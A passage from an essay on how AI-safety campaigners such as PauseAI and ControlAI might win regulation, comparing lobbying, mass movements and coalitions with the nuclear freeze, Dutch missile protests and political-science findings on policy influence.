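Critics have questioned the data too. According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argued that the dataset leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected it. Leaving out failed nonviolent uprisings would make nonviolence look more effective than it is, but it would affect the 3.5% rule only if those uprisings were very large. Mass movements have also become less successful. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard's Ash Center says about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010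 have been defeated.

The biggest problem for AI campaigners is that none of these campaigns was trying to regulate an industry. Uprisings can succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying the government, whereas regulating AI requires officials to enforce a law for years and companies to obey it. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* sympathetically criticises Extinction Rebellion for building its strategy on the 3.5% rule when it was seeking new climate policy in a democracy.

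The Dutch campaign against cruise missiles was a movement in a democracy that did reach the threshold. The usual estimate is that 550,000 people, or 3.8% of the population, marched in The Hague in October 1983, though early news reports gave a slightly lower figure. A petition two years later gathered about 3.7 million signatures. The government postponed its decision but agreed in November 1985 to take the missiles. They never arrived, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap that class of weapon.

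### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign in the United States is the closest earlier case of mass action against an existential risk. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. The proposal was short enough to fit on a ballot paper, and it didn't ask either side to disarm first.

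Volunteers began with local votes. In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the nuclear freeze, and many of the same towns voted for Ronald Reagan as president. More than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed it in March 1982. In June about a million people, 0.4% of Americans, demonstrated in Central Park. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn and nine approved it, with about 60% of votes across the ten states in favour. Churches, unions and doctors' groups supported the campaign, and by late 1983 about 370 city councils had endorsed it.

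The freeze campaign had less success in Congress. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. It passed one by 278 to 149 the following May, after adding a clause that would end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow. Later that month it approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, so some members evidently thought they could vote for the freeze without changing much else. The Senate rejected the resolution that October, and the freeze never became policy.

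About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983. The film can't explain the campaign's growth, because the largest march and most of the state votes had already taken place. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with moving public opinion, but surveys at the time suggested that it did more to make viewers think about nuclear war than to change their views on arms policy. President Reagan saw the film before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

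Reagan came to office in 1981 planning a large military build-up, and he distrusted arms control. His administration opened talks on long-range weapons in 1982, and in January 1984 he gave a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The 1987 treaty that kept the planned missiles out of the Netherlands went further than a freeze for the weapons it covered, because it required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy them.

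Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to this. Lawrence Wittner argues that protests in the United States and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiations, and that peace activists and scientists also influenced the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Beth Fischer argues that Reagan changed his approach before Gorbachev took power, largely because he was horrified by nuclear war, a feeling that deepened when a NATO exercise in November 1983 seemed to alarm Soviet leaders. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev or to the American military build-up.

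The 1984 election doesn't settle the argument. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, supported the freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states, so the movement couldn't win him the presidency. But Reagan had softened his language by then, perhaps partly to stop the issue from hurting him.

Most likely, the campaign failed to win its own demand but made negotiation more attractive to a president who had other reasons to want it. AI campaigners might hope for something similar, though their task is harder in one respect. Reagan and Gorbachev commanded the weapons they agreed to destroy, whereas private companies own the most advanced AI models, and a president would have to compel those companies to stop.

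### When few voters are paying attention

Small organised groups often win without marches, particularly on issues that most voters ignore. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When few voters paid attention, company managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and let them help write the details. Managers lost much of this advantage when an issue became prominent.

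AI policy partly fits this description, since the subject is technical and ranks well below the cost of living among public concerns. An advocate with a good briefing can therefore get a hearing from a legislator who has no fixed view. Companies can do the same, and they can afford many more advocates. If Culpepper is right, low salience helps campaigners get started but helps their opponents more once large sums are at stake.

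*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of who gets their way in politics. They recorded whether each of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy, all of which pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and identified which powerful interest groups supported or opposed it.

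On their own, the views of average citizens predicted policy outcomes. When Gilens and Page put them in one statistical model with the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, the effect of average citizens' views almost disappeared (0.03), while the effects of affluent people (0.76) and interest groups (0.56) remained large. A second model separated business groups from groups with a mass membership, such as unions. Both had some influence, with an effect of 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for membership groups.

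This result seems to favour organising over persuading the general public, but several critics think it exaggerates how powerless ordinary people are. Middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose views matter. Peter Enns pointed out that average citizens therefore often get what they want even if politicians listen only to the rich. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that on the 185 proposals where the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir objected that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes and could underestimate the influence of average citizens.

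In the same data, even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. This simpler finding may be more useful to AI campaigners, because it is much easier to block a policy change in American politics than to win one, and PauseAI and ControlAI mostly want to win changes.

The roles were reversed in 2025, when supporters of the AI industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Opponents only had to block the proposal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* credits public opposition, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn took up, and says PauseAI contributed little by comparison.

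### Three people and 125 lawmakers

ControlAI has tested how far a small group can get by talking to legislators directly. It began approaching UK politicians in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, which calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff for most of this time, but only about three worked on reaching UK lawmakers.

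These figures come from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which declares a conflict of interest. Its two authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

Staff held more than 160 meetings, and almost half of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after being briefed. UK subscribers to the mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates brought in 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting, which this estimate doesn't count.

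The total of 125 includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the two Houses of Parliament, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that relies mainly on pressure from constituents, had gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years. ControlAI was recruiting them about twice as fast, on a much less familiar subject.

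A campaign can recruit lawmakers without changing the law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the group's help. It would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven other MPs from three parties backed it, but the House had not considered it by early June, according to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*.

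On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was considering narrower measures to protect national security.

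Parliament has paid more attention since then. On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI. The next day, Ben Lake was due to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). Lake is one of the supporters listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*.

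On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles, including independent checks on developers and prompt reports of incidents. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He did not announce a bill to regulate the most advanced models.

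ControlAI had asked for some of this. The September letter urged Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and the group had already briefed his office's staff under the previous government. But when the MP Liam Byrne questioned him in committee, Burnham said his intervention had come from the government's AI Security Institute and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also mentioned a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI. Campaigners may have made the intervention more likely, but experts and events seem to have had more to do with its timing.

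The AI industry had far better access to ministers than ControlAI did. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings at the technology department, more than all the groups from outside the industry combined (28). Meetings with ministers are not directly comparable to briefings for backbenchers, and some of the companies' meetings will have been about routine matters. But ministers largely decide which bills pass in Britain, so ControlAI has had most success with people who have less power over legislation.

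Of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, the one with the clearest result in law combined lobbying with a large public following. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for binding cuts in carbon emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support, though signing takes an MP little effort. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and a subject that voters already knew, so the result can't be credited to the letters alone.

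### PauseAI's case for a constituency

PauseAI thinks AI safety lacks voters who will reward politicians for acting. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, believes it and does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with a growing industry, and none of her constituents has written to her about the subject. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

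According to this argument, politicians are like fund managers, who are safer losing money along with everyone else than being wrong alone. A visible movement would make concern about AI look normal, so politicians would risk less by speaking up. This also explains why PauseAI doesn't mind if supporters' letters are unpolished. The letters show that voters care, and professional advocates can explain the risks.

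"I need to see more public support" can also be a polite way of saying no, and one politician's request is weak evidence. The 125 lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement did so without much pressure from voters. PauseAI could fairly reply that a politician gives up little by signing a statement. The freeze campaign supports that reply, since the House that voted for a freeze also funded a new missile.

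A harder objection is that concern about AI has to affect how people vote. PauseAI can show a politician that a few hundred constituents care about AI, but most voters still put the economy first, and a few hundred votes might matter only in a marginal seat. PauseAI's best answer is that it needs an organisation in place before a crisis makes AI a priority, because nobody can build one in the few weeks when politicians are paying attention. This has some support from the autumn of 2026, when tens of thousands of people reportedly signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in a few days, and it had difficulty getting them to turn up in person.

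### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against building a mass movement in September 2025, before most of the current campaigns began street protests. His main argument is that nobody knows yet which policies will be useful in a few years, so advocates have to keep changing their demands. An expert group can do this quickly, but members of a movement may see it as betrayal. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

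A movement also needs to know whether it is making progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and if seat belts don't reduce them enough, they can move on to speed limits without confusing anybody. There is no such count for the risk of extinction. Leicht expects members to drift towards issues with clearer results, such as jobs or the environment, and expects politicians to satisfy them with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

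He also fears that a movement would damage existing support. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what many other voters think. Opponents who can show that wealthy donors paid to organise the protesters can dismiss those other voters too. If protesters do something foolish or violent, critics will blame policy researchers funded by the same donors. Some have already tried to link campaigners to the attack on Sam Altman's home.

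PauseAI has designed its organisation partly to prevent this. National groups sign a charter, and the international body can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI supports a treaty that binds every country and doesn't depend on the size of any particular model, so new technology is less likely to make the demand obsolete. It also refuses to work with groups it expects to encourage violence.

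These measures should help PauseAI control what its branches say, but they give it no control over people who march beside it or over which parts of its message a minister acts on. The freeze resolution, with its escape clause, is a good precedent for Leicht's fear of weak substitutes. But the Dutch and American peace movements each kept a single demand for years without turning into campaigns about something else. Having simple demands probably helped them, which also favours a pause over a long list of technical rules.

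Leicht proposes narrow groups instead, each speaking for people with a particular interest. Encode, a youth organisation, has made progress by supporting laws against sexual images of children. Artists could work on copyright and unions on jobs. Such groups are harder to take over, and nobody can accuse them of hiding their real aim. But they would mostly win narrow laws, and none would have an obvious reason to use its influence to push for a treaty about superintelligence, which the campaigners in this dispute most want.

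### A coalition with unions and other causes

Others want to bring those interests together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who thinks AI campaigners can learn from the variety of the climate movement. Some climate groups try to change public opinion, while others buy shares in energy companies or campaign for green candidates. They disagree about a lot, but they all want to limit warming. Rogers isn't sure people worried about AI could agree on a comparable goal, and suggests their organisations meet regularly to look for one.

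Unions could add a lot to such a coalition because they have paid staff, members who already know one another and long experience of winning concessions from companies. Some can also strike. In Gilens and Page's data, membership groups had influence that public opinion alone seemed to lack.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm an alliance of this kind, and gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US would instead welcome anyone who supports the same solution, whatever their reasons. The freeze worked this way, since a bishop and a union official could vote for the same sentence for different reasons.

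That only works if no partner settles early, as a union might if companies offered a good deal on redundancy pay. Campaigners could reduce this risk by agreeing not to settle separately and by asking for something that serves both aims, such as a public regulator with the power to delay a new model.

A coalition could also make AI a party issue, as happened with climate change in the United States. De Simone says campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". Most Republicans would see the best-known partners in Irreplaceable's October walkout as left-wing. Prominent conservatives helped lead the successful opposition to the ban on state AI laws. To win votes in Congress, a coalition would need some partners whom Republicans trust, such as churches or parents' groups.

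### What a few people can do, and what needs more

The three positions conflict less if different people take on different roles. PauseAI borrows a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, in which a movement needs ordinary citizens who accept the cause, organisers, reformers inside institutions and rebels who force the issue into the news. The British campaign against the slave trade combined several of these roles. A committee formed in 1787 lobbied Parliament while public support grew, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. The campaign shows that lobbying and building public support can work together, though it took two decades, which is too long for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

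Radical and moderate groups can also get in each other's way, though radicals sometimes help. According to Social Change Lab research reported by Transformer, Insulate Britain made home insulation a prominent issue by blocking roads, even though the public disliked the protests. More moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only when the public can easily tell them apart, which is harder when they share donors.

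Some of the tasks need very few people. A small team can do research that makes AI easier to control, and its results don't depend on how many people support it. ControlAI wrote a bill with a handful of staff and some parliamentary lawyers, and a committee of 11 MPs listed what British law lacks. ControlAI's three advisers have shown that raising an issue with politicians also takes few people.

How many people it takes to win a legislative vote against a well-funded opponent depends on the country. A British government with a large majority can usually pass what it likes, so in principle a few people could succeed by convincing the prime minister. In the United States, a bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. By December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a regulator that could block dangerous models,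 according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A network of political funds backed by technology investors had started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Campaigners can't match that money, so they would need to offer politicians votes and volunteers.

They would also need supporters after a law passed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety was largely the work of insiders, and President Trump cancelled it. The European Union has moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Neither measure had a large group of voters ready to defend it.

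An international treaty would be the hardest to win, because campaigners would need enough support in several countries at once. In the United States, 67 senators would have to approve it if all 100 voted, so an organised minority of 34 could block it.
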